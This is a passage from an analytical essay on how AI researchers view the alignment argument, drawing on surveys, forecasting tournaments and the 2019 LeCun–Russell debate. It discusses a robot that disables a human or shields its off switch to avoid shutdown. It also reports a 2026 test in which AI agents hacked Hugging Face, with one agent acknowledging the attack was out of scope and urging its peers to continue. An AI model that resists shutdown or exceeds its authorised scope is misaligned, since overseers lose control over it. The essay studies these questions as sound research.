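His correlations are too weak to support much of this. The strongest, between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the off-switch statement, was 0.30, so this knowledge accounts for about 9% of the variation in answers to that statement. The ten safety researchers could have produced a good part of this correlation. Their average answer to the off-switch statement was about 1.2 standard deviations below everyone else's. If their knowledge of instrumental convergence was 1.5 standard deviations above everyone else's, they alone would produce a correlation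 of about 0.15, even if knowledge made no difference among the other respondents.

The direction of causation is also unclear, because people who find AI risk plausible have more reason to read about it and so learn its vocabulary. A sceptic could also use Field's reasoning to argue that worry about AI comes from not knowing enough machine learning. Respondents who knew more about Markov random fields, a type of statistical model, were more likely to agree that AGI is too far away to worry about. That correlation was 0.28, almost as strong as the strongest correlation for safety concepts.

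An experiment within the survey avoided self-selection by randomly assigning each respondent one of four short readings: Russell's passage, an older essay by Bill Joy on dangerous technologies, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future, or a Wired article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Respondents found Russell's passage the most convincing, but none of the readings changed opinions significantly. Only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, or about 22 for each reading, so Field could have missed a moderate effect. Reading an excerpt for five minutes is also very different from knowing a literature. The experiment does not support the idea that unfamiliarity causes scepticism, but it is too small to be strong evidence against it.

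### Language researchers, regions and sectors

The low acceptance among Gates's language researchers fits a larger survey from 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that Michael and colleagues surveyed 327 people who had published at computational-linguistics conferences, out of a target population of 6,323. They asked whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Of those who answered, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed.

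This survey result is now mostly of historical interest, because it shows what language researchers thought before their field produced ChatGPT. It is also an imperfect measure of whether they accepted the alignment argument. A respondent could agree because she feared that a malfunctioning early-warning system would start a war, or disagree because she expected misaligned systems to do harm on a smaller scale. Only about 5% of those contacted responded, so non-response bias could also be substantial.

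AI Impacts' samples are much larger, but its published breakdowns cover extreme outcomes, not Russell's argument. In 2023, respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates gave a median chance of 10% to human extinction or a similar disaster, while those who had studied in Europe or North America gave 5%. The group that studied in Asia also expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years sooner than the others, which may partly explain its higher estimate of the risk.

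Academics and people in industry both gave a median of 5%, but people in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among people who didn't reply. Women generally gave lower probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. If anything, these breakdowns suggest that employer and gender matter less than people's expectations about AI.

Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject gave a median 9% chance of extinction or a similar disaster, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little. The article's other figures are hard to reconcile with these. In one table, 71% of those who had thought a lot gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, which would put their median above 10%. Another table gives a median of 5% for people who had "thought more". It is plausible that people who had thought more about the subject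 gave higher estimates, but the 71% figure is unreliable.

### The people most worried about AI

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an event for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people put the chance at 70% or more.

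The median in AI Impacts' 2024 survey was 10%, but that survey asked about disasters caused by AI, while the summit's question covered any cause and set a deadline. The summit's respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One did not count it as disempowerment if humans lost control but their considered preferences still shaped what happened.

Selection bias makes the figure an even poorer guide to what experts in general think. People who consider the risk negligible rarely make a career of reducing it, and the organisers would have had little reason to invite them. The survey is more informative about disagreements among people who take the risk seriously.

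Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted the field to put more or much more of its resources into work on people using AI to seize power. The group leaned very slightly towards putting fewer resources into work on takeover by misaligned AI, though those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more and those who expected it later leaned towards less. Someone who favours fewer resources at the margin may still think misalignment extremely dangerous, since they may believe it already gets more attention than the alternatives. Attendees also disagreed about whether current models are seriously misaligned. So even in this community, people who accept the alignment argument do not all treat misalignment as the first priority.

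### Ethics researchers and safety researchers

Many researchers in AI ethics study discrimination, misinformation and the power of technology companies. Some of them object strongly to talk of AI takeover. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, cite critics who call such concerns "hypothetical" or "nonsense", and others who think these concerns distract from existing harms.

Yet ethics researchers often describe the mechanism behind the alignment argument themselves. A standard example in their literature is a recommendation system, much like YouTube's, that maximises clicks and makes its users angrier and more divided.

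They object to the phrase "what their designers intended" in Gates's sentence. If a company wants clicks and its system delivers them, the system has done what its designers intended, but users still suffer. Aligning the system better with the company would not help those users. Police face recognition raises a similar problem. Training it on more varied faces may reduce wrongful arrests, but it also gives the police a better tool for tracking people they have no good reason to track. An ethics researcher can therefore accept that objectives are often wrong and still think the argument leaves out the most important question, which is whose objectives they are.

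When looking for the fault, safety researchers usually ask what a model is optimising, while ethics researchers often study the model together with the institution that uses it, and expect the harm to fall unequally. A biased hiring system doesn't need to be highly intelligent to do damage, and it may do more damage because it is incompetent. To people who study such systems, an argument about highly intelligent ones can seem to address a different problem.

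Jha and colleagues argue that the disagreement must be partly about facts. Since almost nobody wants an AI takeover, they infer that researchers with other priorities find takeover implausible. Some clearly do, but the inference is too strong, because a researcher can think takeover fairly plausible and still believe she can do more about biased hiring software this year.

There is little direct evidence on ethics researchers. Gates's team put people interested in fairness and ethical AI into the near-term safety group, where 14 of 17 accepted the alignment argument at some point. The group also included people who worked on security, robustness and alignment, so the ethics researchers' views cannot be separated from the group's result. But there is no sign in it that people interested in fairness and ethical AI generally reject the argument.

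According to Jha and colleagues, Roytburg and Miller found in 2025 that papers on AI ethics and AI safety each tend to cite work from their own community. A researcher in one community could therefore know the other mainly through its critics.

### One word, several problems

Research communities give different answers partly because they use the word "alignment" differently. Jha and colleagues distinguish three meanings. Engineers often call a model aligned if it reliably does the task that users or developers give it. Researchers concerned with social harm may call a system misaligned if it makes an undesirable trend worse, even when it works as intended. Researchers concerned about AI takeover call a system aligned if it is not pursuing outcomes people would want to prevent. The phrase "AI alignment" came from this last group around 2016, and the other uses spread later.

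Researchers who all say they support alignment may still judge the same change differently. If a developer trains a language model to invent fewer facts, users get a more reliable product and less misinformation spreads, so an engineer and an ethics researcher would both probably welcome the change. Someone worried about AI takeover might hesitate, because a model with a more accurate picture of its situation could also be better at deceiving its overseers.

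This ambiguity weakens surveys that use the word "alignment" without defining it. In Field's survey, 47% said they knew the alignment problem "well" or "fairly well", more than twice the share who said the same of instrumental convergence. Some may have been thinking of the everyday work of training chatbots to follow instructions. That could explain why familiarity with alignment was almost unrelated to respondents' opinions, while familiarity with the more specialised terms was modestly related to them. Gates and AI Impacts avoided the problem by stating an argument instead of relying on the word.

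### Knowledge, self-selection or experience

Subfields in which more people had heard of alignment accepted the argument more often, but this familiarity seems to explain only a small part of the differences. The published correlations imply that all nine inference researchers and 14 of the 20 reinforcement-learning researchers had heard of alignment, compared with 40 of 96 interviewees overall. However, interviewees who had heard of it were only about nine percentage points more likely to accept the argument. That would put acceptance among reinforcement-learning researchers at about 60%, close to the 58% for all interviewees, but 70% of them accepted it. Having heard of alignment is a crude measure of knowledge, so a better measure might explain more.

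Self-selection best explains the views of safety researchers, many of whom chose their field because they were worried about AI. It explains the other groups' views less well, since people do not usually take up computer vision because they doubt the alignment argument. Most of Gates's interviewees had never heard of the argument by that name.

The systems that researchers work with could explain some of the remaining differences. Reward hacking is a common problem in reinforcement learning, whereas a vision system that mistakes a dog for a wolf has made an error without exploiting a flaw in its objective. If such experience matters, reinforcement-learning researchers should be unusually receptive to the alignment argument but not to the instrumental-incentives argument, since in 2022 they had no comparable experience of systems avoiding shutdown. The interviews fit this prediction. Only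 30% of reinforcement-learning researchers never accepted the alignment argument, compared with 42% of all interviewees. For the instrumental-incentives argument, the figures were 42% and 40%. This pattern is only suggestive, because the group had about 20 people.

Researchers' experience may also affect what they expect from AI. Of the 21 vision researchers, 11 thought advanced AI would ever arrive, compared with 62 of the 73 other interviewees who answered. People who expected advanced AI accepted the alignment argument about twice as often as those who didn't. If vision researchers had differed from the rest only in this expectation, about 52% of them would never have called the argument valid. The actual figure was 57%, so most of their extra scepticism may have come from doubt that highly intelligent systems will exist.

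Language researchers would be a good group for testing whether experience shapes opinion. In Gates's interviews, none of them were in the group that expected advanced AI within 50 years. Since then, language models have become the basis of the most capable AI systems, and many of them now take actions as well as produce text. If experience does shape opinion, language researchers should have moved towards the alignment argument faster than researchers whose systems changed less. Nobody appears to have repeated Gates's question and compared the answers by subfield.

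## Whether discussion changes researchers' minds

Five to six months after the 2022 interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the 97 interviewees, and 82 replied. Of these, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Yet in two later exercises, people who disagreed about AI risk argued for weeks or months and hardly changed their views. Most of Gates's interviewees had never heard of AI alignment, whereas many participants in the later exercises already had firm opinions.

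### What the interviewees reported

In a follow-up, Gates asked researchers whether the interview had "a lasting effect on your beliefs", yes or no, but did not ask which beliefs had changed or in which direction. The 51% who answered yes is therefore not the share whom Gates persuaded. Someone could truthfully answer yes after learning that alignment is a research field, or after becoming surer that the alignment argument fails.

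The study also had no control group. The follow-up took place in the summer of 2022, and researchers who had become more worried because of AI systems released that spring might have credited the interview instead. Gates could have separated the two effects by interviewing a similar group about something else, such as research funding, and asking them about AI risk at the same times. Without that comparison, the answers mainly show that many people remembered the conversation and thought it had mattered to them. The high reply rate at least rules out that only enthusiasts answered.

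Gates also asked some people near the end of the interview whether they had changed their minds about anything. Of the 58 who answered, 24 (41%) said yes. But Gates added this question partway through the project and tended not to ask people who seemed very unlikely to have changed their minds, especially if they seemed frustrated. If none of the other 39 interviewees had changed their minds, the share would fall to 25%. The true figure is probably between the two.

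People who said at the end of the conversation that they had changed their minds were more likely to report a lasting effect months later (a correlation of 0.49 among 50 people). Their first answers were therefore probably not just politeness, although an agreeable person might say yes both times.

For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people before and after a Harvard talk about Soares's book, which avoided relying on people's memory of having changed their minds. The 89 people who completed both surveys were mostly members of the public, and only eight were faculty or academic researchers. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similar disaster, if companies developed it largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised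 their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

This fits Gates's impression that people who had not thought about advanced AI before were the most likely to revise their forecasts. But Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study, and another 40 people answered only the first survey, perhaps because the talk had not impressed them. The second survey also came straight after the event, so it can't show whether the change lasted. Field's small experiment, which did assign readings at random, found no significant effect on opinion.

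### Who became interested in alignment research

Gates spent more than 40 hours looking for characteristics that predicted how a conversation would go. Neither a researcher's expectations about when advanced AI would arrive nor their acceptance of the arguments predicted whether the interview would have a lasting effect. The interviews may have affected people new to alignment more, but Gates found it hard to tell.

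Interest in working on alignment was slightly easier to predict. People who expected advanced AI sooner were more interested, and academics were somewhat more interested than people in industry. Researchers with a high h-index were no more interested than others. The three interviewees who already worked on alignment were all academics who expected advanced AI within 50 years and accepted both of Gates's arguments. Gates did not publish the full working, and some of these patterns may be due to chance.

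Gates suspected that interviewees understood the question about working on alignment to mean whether they were free to take on a project close to their existing research. This would help explain why those who accepted the alignment argument were no more interested in working on it than those who didn't. For example, a doctoral student with two years of funding left for a thesis on image compression may find the argument convincing but be unable to act on it.

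Gates thought it strange that none of the people who later reported a new action at work had said in the interview that they were interested in working on alignment. The numbers are too small to conclude much from this. About 12 people reported a new action, and only 13 of the 55 who answered the question about working on alignment were potentially interested. If about seven of the 12 answered it, the chance that none of them was interested would be roughly one in seven, even if interest and later action were unrelated.

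### Which introductions researchers liked

Gates and a collaborator also tested written and recorded introductions to AI safety on about 28 authors from leading machine-learning conferences. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* describes how the researchers rated eight pieces, from 1 to 7, on how much they liked them, agreed with them and found them informative. The overall order of preference was:

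1. Jacob Steinhardt's "More is Different for AI"
2. Gates's own talk about the interviews
3. Sam Bowman's appeal to language researchers to engage with AI safety
4. John Schulman's answers to common arguments about alignment
5. Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine"
6. Paul Christiano's overview of alignment research
7. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard with deep learning
8. A talk by Joe Carlsmith on power-seeking AI

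The researchers preferred technical pieces, usually by other machine-learning researchers, to philosophical ones. Many asked for empirical evidence and disliked speculation or an emphasis on fear. Gates and the collaborator concluded that pieces popular among people already worried about AI may not work well for machine-learning researchers.

But researchers can like a piece without being persuaded by it. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling* pointed out that Steinhardt's posts barely discuss alignment and don't explicitly claim that AI could cause human extinction. A researcher could fully agree with the posts and remain unconcerned. One commenter suspected that the researchers disliked the content of the other pieces rather than the presentation, and suggested asking how much each piece had changed their minds.

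The ranking is also uncertain. Steinhardt's posts averaged 5.7 for liking and Gates's talk 5.4, a difference that chance could easily explain. Everyone went through the pieces in the same order over about three and a half hours, and the three least popular came consecutively in the middle. They could also see the authors' names, so some of Steinhardt's advantage may have come from his reputation in machine learning.

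### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) gave people much longer to persuade one another. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Eighty were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, and 89 were experts, many of them on particular threats such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics. They explained their forecasts to one another in writing, and FRI offered bonuses to people who gave persuasive reasons and correctly predicted other participants' forecasts.

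The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

The format may have been partly responsible. Participants who commented on FRI's announcement recalled anonymous teammates, hastily written notes and waits of more than a week for a reply. One had never had a really productive disagreement in a comment thread and wanted calls instead. Another commenter said that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

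Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest instead that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely when a forecast was too distant to check. The people most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

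By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its report *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals' accuracy was not significantly related to their estimates of long-term risk, so the results don't vindicate the experts' greater worry about AI.

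### Eight weeks of structured discussion

In April and May 2023, FRI tried again with 22 people, chosen because they disagreed strongly about AI. The sceptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned group consisted of 11 experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. They read background material and discussed their forecasts online and in video calls. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives these median answers:

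| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI better than humans at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
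| Chance that AI severely harms humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The gap in estimates for 2100 narrowed by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its estimate. This probably overstates the effect of discussion, because many participants attributed their changes to something else. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments can't explain the remaining gap.

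Both groups expected very capable AI this century, so this was not the disagreement about whether advanced AI will ever exist that divided Gates's interviewees. FRI identified four main disagreements instead:

- how long AI will take to become far more capable than humans in every relevant area
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing every human would remain difficult for an advanced AI
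- how well society will respond to the danger

Only the second is close to the first half of the alignment argument. The third and fourth concern the danger. A sceptic could accept the first half and still estimate the risk at 0.12%, particularly because FRI counted only extinction or a near-total and practically permanent collapse as an existential catastrophe. Humans could lose control of their future without either happening.

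The groups also started from different assumptions. Sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and gave little weight to arguments with many steps. Concerned participants pointed out that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. More discussion of AI alone might not resolve this difference, because the groups disagree about which kind of evidence to trust when predicting something unprecedented.

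FRI asked participants to find *cruxes*, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates most. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only slightly, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

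An example from FRI shows why even an informative answer would leave people far apart. A sceptic puts the risk at 1% and gives some warning sign a 20% chance of appearing. If it appears, her estimate rises to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, it falls to 0.41%. She would be taking the evidence seriously, since the sign would more than triple her estimate, but she would still be much closer to 1% than to someone who thinks the risk is 25%.

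Sceptics generally found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour in real systems would change their estimates. Gates's interviewees and the readers in the study of introductions had asked for similar evidence. The 2026 incidents involving frontier systems are more relevant than another debate would be to researchers who reason this way.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) later published the project in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. Its result may not be unusual. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, scholars who had worked with their opponents on a range of disputes were asked whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave more complicated answers, for example that both theories had evolved a bit. Most of FRI's participants were not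 machine-learning researchers, so the project is better evidence about how people argue over AI risk than about what researchers in the field would do.

### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, both became publicly worried about AI in 2023. Kestin and Soares note that in May of that year they signed the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

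Hinton left Google the same month so that he could speak freely. He told the New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. In other interviews he said he had come to think digital systems might learn better than brains. He said large language models had far fewer connections than a human brain but knew much more than any one person, and thousands of copies of a model could share whatever one copy learned.

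Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee in July that he and Hinton had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could come within a few years or decades. ChatGPT and the models that followed had surprised him. He has also said that he knew about the possible dangers for years but didn't pay enough attention to them, partly because he wanted to feel good about his work. Karger and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the tournament, but Bengio, who resisted the evidence at first, later changed his mind.

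Both men changed their minds chiefly about how soon highly intelligent systems might arrive and, in Hinton's case, how capable such systems could become. Neither was persuaded mainly by a new argument that systems would fail to do what their designers intended. Their new views would make the alignment argument more urgent for anyone who already accepted it, but they give someone who thinks developers can specify objectives well no reason to reconsider.

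Their announcements had no visible effect on how the wider field rated Russell's problem. The rating was slightly lower in the AI Impacts survey of October 2023 than in 2022. The announcements may still have made it easier for other researchers to discuss the subject, but the survey question did not measure that.

### Researchers who became less worried

Someone who becomes less worried about AI has less reason to resign or sign a statement, so public announcements give a one-sided picture of how opinion changes. FRI's project, which recorded every participant's estimates, found that six of the 11 concerned participants became less worried. Three of the six said this was because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. They had become more hopeful about society's response, but could still accept the alignment argument in full.

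The two self-described experts who lowered their estimates at the Harvard event may have been responding to the argument itself. Kestin and Soares speculate that experts were more receptive to a question Kestin raised on stage, whether learning from human writing makes language models easier to align. But nobody asked the two why they changed their answers, and a shift by two people out of ten could easily be chance.

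## The published debate between prominent researchers

In 2019 several well-known AI researchers debated on Facebook whether a machine with a fixed goal would stop people from switching it off. They started with the instrumental-incentives argument but soon moved to the alignment argument, and neither side distinguished between them.

The discussion began with *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American on 26 September 2019 by Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argued that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. The two went together among our primate ancestors, but orangutans are also intelligent, and they live largely alone, with only the males occasionally fighting for mates. LeCun and Zador saw no reason for AI systems to have a survival instinct, because they never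 went through natural selection.

### The 2019 exchange

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the comments under LeCun's post. In one of them, Elliot Olds replied with the instrumental-incentives argument, using the example of a machine whose goal is to make money on the stock market.

Stuart Russell then described a toy Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of an agent making a series of choices. In his example, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell wrote that the best plan includes pressing the button, however small the chance that the human will interrupt. He called this "a simple mathematical observation".

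Yoshua Bengio asked LeCun to respond, and LeCun gave five answers:

- The robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee.
- Designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
- Competent designers would also include a way to add new terms to the objective when the machine misbehaved.
- Any machine is vulnerable to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a person who is far more intelligent than it is.
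- A second machine built only to stop the first would always win, given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

LeCun denied that anyone would build the robot Russell described, though he did not dispute Russell's mathematics. Zador added that killing people would be a risky plan for any robot that wasn't all-powerful, and that an all-powerful one could protect itself in countless other ways, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

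Invented numbers can illustrate what a safeguard would have to do. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, there is a 1% chance that the human will switch the robot off first, and using either the button or the force field carries no penalty.

| Robot's plan | Expected score from coffee alone | Expected score with a penalty of 1 for harming a person |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the human alone | 0.99 | 0.99 |
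| Switch off the human | 1 | 0 |
| Put a force field around the off switch | 1 | 1 |

The penalty stops the robot from harming the human, as LeCun expected, but the robot then does best by shielding its switch. A penalty for any interference with the switch would solve that problem too, so a simple term can be enough if the designers think of the right one. Richard Mallah, another participant, doubted that designers could add every necessary caveat and pointed out that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe.

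LeCun compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes would kill people. He agreed that this was true, but asked why anyone would leave out the brakes. Francesca Rossi similarly asked why people would build machines that didn't share our values. Russell answered, "That's what we are doing, all the time," and gave the example of social-media systems that maximise clicks. In what he calls the "standard model" of AI, designers give a machine a fixed objective to optimise.

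LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell thought this proved his point, since Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found the story unremarkable, because people had noticed the bad effects and corrected them.

Both men had a point about Facebook. The company's mistake supports the alignment argument because competent engineers chose a bad objective. The correction shows that people can fix such a mistake when the system cannot resist, but it provides little evidence about the kind of machine Russell first described, which could foresee the fix and prevent it.

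Bengio suggested that the disagreement might partly be about how much risk is acceptable. Perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing misaligned values, and Russell was not. A 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, so two people could agree on the probability and still disagree about whether to worry. LeCun did not think the risk was high, and wrote that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell offered climate change as a counterexample, since nobody designed fossil-fuel companies to threaten humanity. LeCun did not respond directly to that example.

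LeCun also proposed using equally powerful AI systems to set the objectives. He compared them to the judge in a generative adversarial network, where one neural network produces images and another, the judge, tries to tell them from real ones. Bengio pointed out that such judges tend to be biased. If the judge in LeCun's example stays fixed, the first network overoptimises its score and ends up producing a single kind of output.

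Near the end, LeCun listed what he thought they agreed on. Nobody can foresee every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to change a machine's objective, must do so when harm appears, and should be able to make small changes as easily as they teach children. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a powerful machine with a bad and "(somehow) un-modifiable" objective.

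Russell's first comment suggests that if a machine resists being switched off because that would stop it reaching its goal, it has the same reason to prevent anyone from changing the goal. LeCun never explained why a very capable machine would leave the mechanism for changing its objective alone. Russell called the idea of a specialised machine policing the others "frankly terrifying", but didn't explain why it couldn't work. Bengio, who commented last, worried that as machines and organisations become more powerful, their mistakes will become more damaging and leave less time to react.

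Alex Turner, who studies power-seeking in AI, wrote on his website, TurnTrout, that the two sides should have been debating how likely it is that seeking power is a machine's best plan, across the objectives it might have. Russell's robot shows only that seeking power can be the best plan. Zador came closest to discussing the probability when he guessed that killing everyone would almost never be the best plan, but he didn't calculate anything.

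### LeCun's guardrails

LeCun has since described the safeguards in more detail. According to The Decoder, he proposes building AI systems that can act only to achieve the goals people give them, within guardrails. The most important guardrails would be subservience to humans and empathy, supplemented by many simpler rules, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm around near people, "especially if you're holding a kitchen knife."

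Such a machine would need what LeCun calls a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. LeCun explains in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that the machine could then search for a series of actions that leads to a chosen result. A guardrail would remove some plans from the search. A kitchen robot might find that the fastest way to chop an onion is to reach past someone while holding a knife, but the guardrail would make it reject that plan and wait until the person moves.

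This is more dependable in principle than training a language model on examples of good behaviour and hoping it behaves well in other situations. People could also read the rules and change them. LeCun said in a February 2025 talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, that AI systems should be safe "by design" rather than by fine-tuning.

But the rules still have to capture what people want. The kitchen robot could obey the knife rule by locking everyone out of the kitchen. "Empathy" is much harder to specify than the distance between a knife and a hand, so the machine would probably need a learned measure of it, which would be another proxy.

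LeCun's design also brings back a problem he had said existing systems didn't have. In 2019 he told Russell that developers trained AI systems on an objective in advance and the systems then did their task without regard to it, so they couldn't deviate spontaneously. The machine he proposes would pursue an objective while it acts. If it searched well enough, it would be the sort of planner Russell's argument describes, and its safety would depend on the guardrails being right.

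### Would an intelligent machine know what we meant?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has a different reason for doubting that an intelligent machine would pursue a badly stated goal to disaster. He thinks no program could be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of the goals people gave it "without understanding the ways in which it was causing problems for those same humans." Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, likewise thinks a truly intelligent system would understand what people meant.

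Russell answered Brooks in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article based on his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He accepted that the machine might know it was causing problems, but argued that if those problems involve things people left out of its objective, they are "none of its concern". He wrote that making a self-driving car a better driver won't lead it to refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17.

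Russell's reply is effective against the claim that understanding alone is enough. It is less effective when applied to a system trained to do what people mean, because Russell assumes a fixed objective that omits people's wishes. He would need a separate argument to show that training leaves them out.

One example for his side comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, quotes METR's investigation, in which one agent wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope". It added that the task was impossible, that its peers were doing it and that they should continue. So at least one agent could describe what its developers intended and still recommended doing something else, though one message doesn't show how often this happens.

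### Is it too early to worry?

Andrew Ng, another leading machine-learning researcher, compared worrying about dangerous superintelligence to worrying about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". Russell replied that the right time to start work on a danger depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the danger will arrive. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, he argued, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. He also thought Ng's comparison was wrong because AI companies are already spending heavily on more capable systems, which is more like moving the human race to Mars without considering what people will breathe.

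The asteroid comparison is also imperfect, because astronomers could calculate an asteroid's path and test ways to deflect it, whereas in 2019 nobody knew what kind of AI system would need to be made safe. LeCun had raised this difficulty in the Facebook thread, writing that without some visible path to autonomous machines "we are arguing about the sex of angels." Russell answered that improving a machine that pursues the wrong objective is dangerous, and that people can see this without knowing how a future system will achieve its objective. His answer was a good reason to study objectives in general, but it gave engineers little to build or test.

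Experts now expect advanced AI sooner, which weakens Ng's comparison. Respondents to AI Impacts' 2016 survey gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence within about 45 years, while respondents in 2024 gave an even chance within about 18 years. If making such systems safe takes 20 years of work, researchers could have waited about 25 years to start under the 2016 forecast, but under the 2024 forecast they should already have started.

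Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, compared people who warned about AI to the weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms, and said they often ignored its benefits, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Russell answered that nobody calls nuclear engineers Luddites for wanting to control fission. After Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, several countries gave up nuclear power or planned to, so people also lost many of its benefits because of poor safety. This is a fair answer to Etzioni, who had questioned the motives of people who raise the danger, though it doesn't prove that AI is dangerous.

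Russell gave a similar answer to the psychologist Steven Pinker, who expected the "culture of safety in advanced societies" to remove serious risks from AI. Russell wrote that a culture of safety consists of people who point out possible failures and find ways to prevent them. The same reply applies to Gates's interviewees who expected normal development to solve the problem.

### Institutions instead of perfect objectives

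Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a stronger case for relying on society in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). In Großmann's summary, they argue that people and institutions will continue to mediate the effects of AI. On this view, a wrong objective need not lead to disaster, because other things also determine what a system does in the world.

For example, Gates's CEO AI could find a profitable plan that harms its workers, but a board would have to approve the plan, a bank might refuse to finance it, and a court could stop it. These institutions need only enough information and power to block the worst plans, and they don't need to know how to write human values as a formula. LeCun made a similar point in 2019 when he said that laws have dealt with misaligned people, companies and governments for millennia.

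Russell's example of fossil-fuel companies is the natural objection. These companies operated among governments, courts and scientists, yet in his account they outwitted everyone else. Institutions can fail slowly and publicly, even when the people they are meant to restrain are no more intelligent than anyone else. But institutions also made cars and aircraft much safer, so the question is how well they would cope with AI.

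Großmann agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that institutions matter, but thinks AI will also change them. Many institutions depend on some actions taking a lot of effort. People have always been able to send a public body hundreds of comments or applications, but few did because it was so much work. AI makes this easy, and could overwhelm an office designed for the number of letters people can write. If so, institutions can't be a fixed safety barrier around AI, because they will need repair too.

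### Großmann's case against solving alignment

In a paper published in November 2026, Gerrit Großmann of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence accepts much of the alignment argument but opposes treating alignment as a problem that researchers can solve once and for all. He quotes MIRI's demand that AI development stop until researchers have solved alignment, and warns that such a solution may never come.

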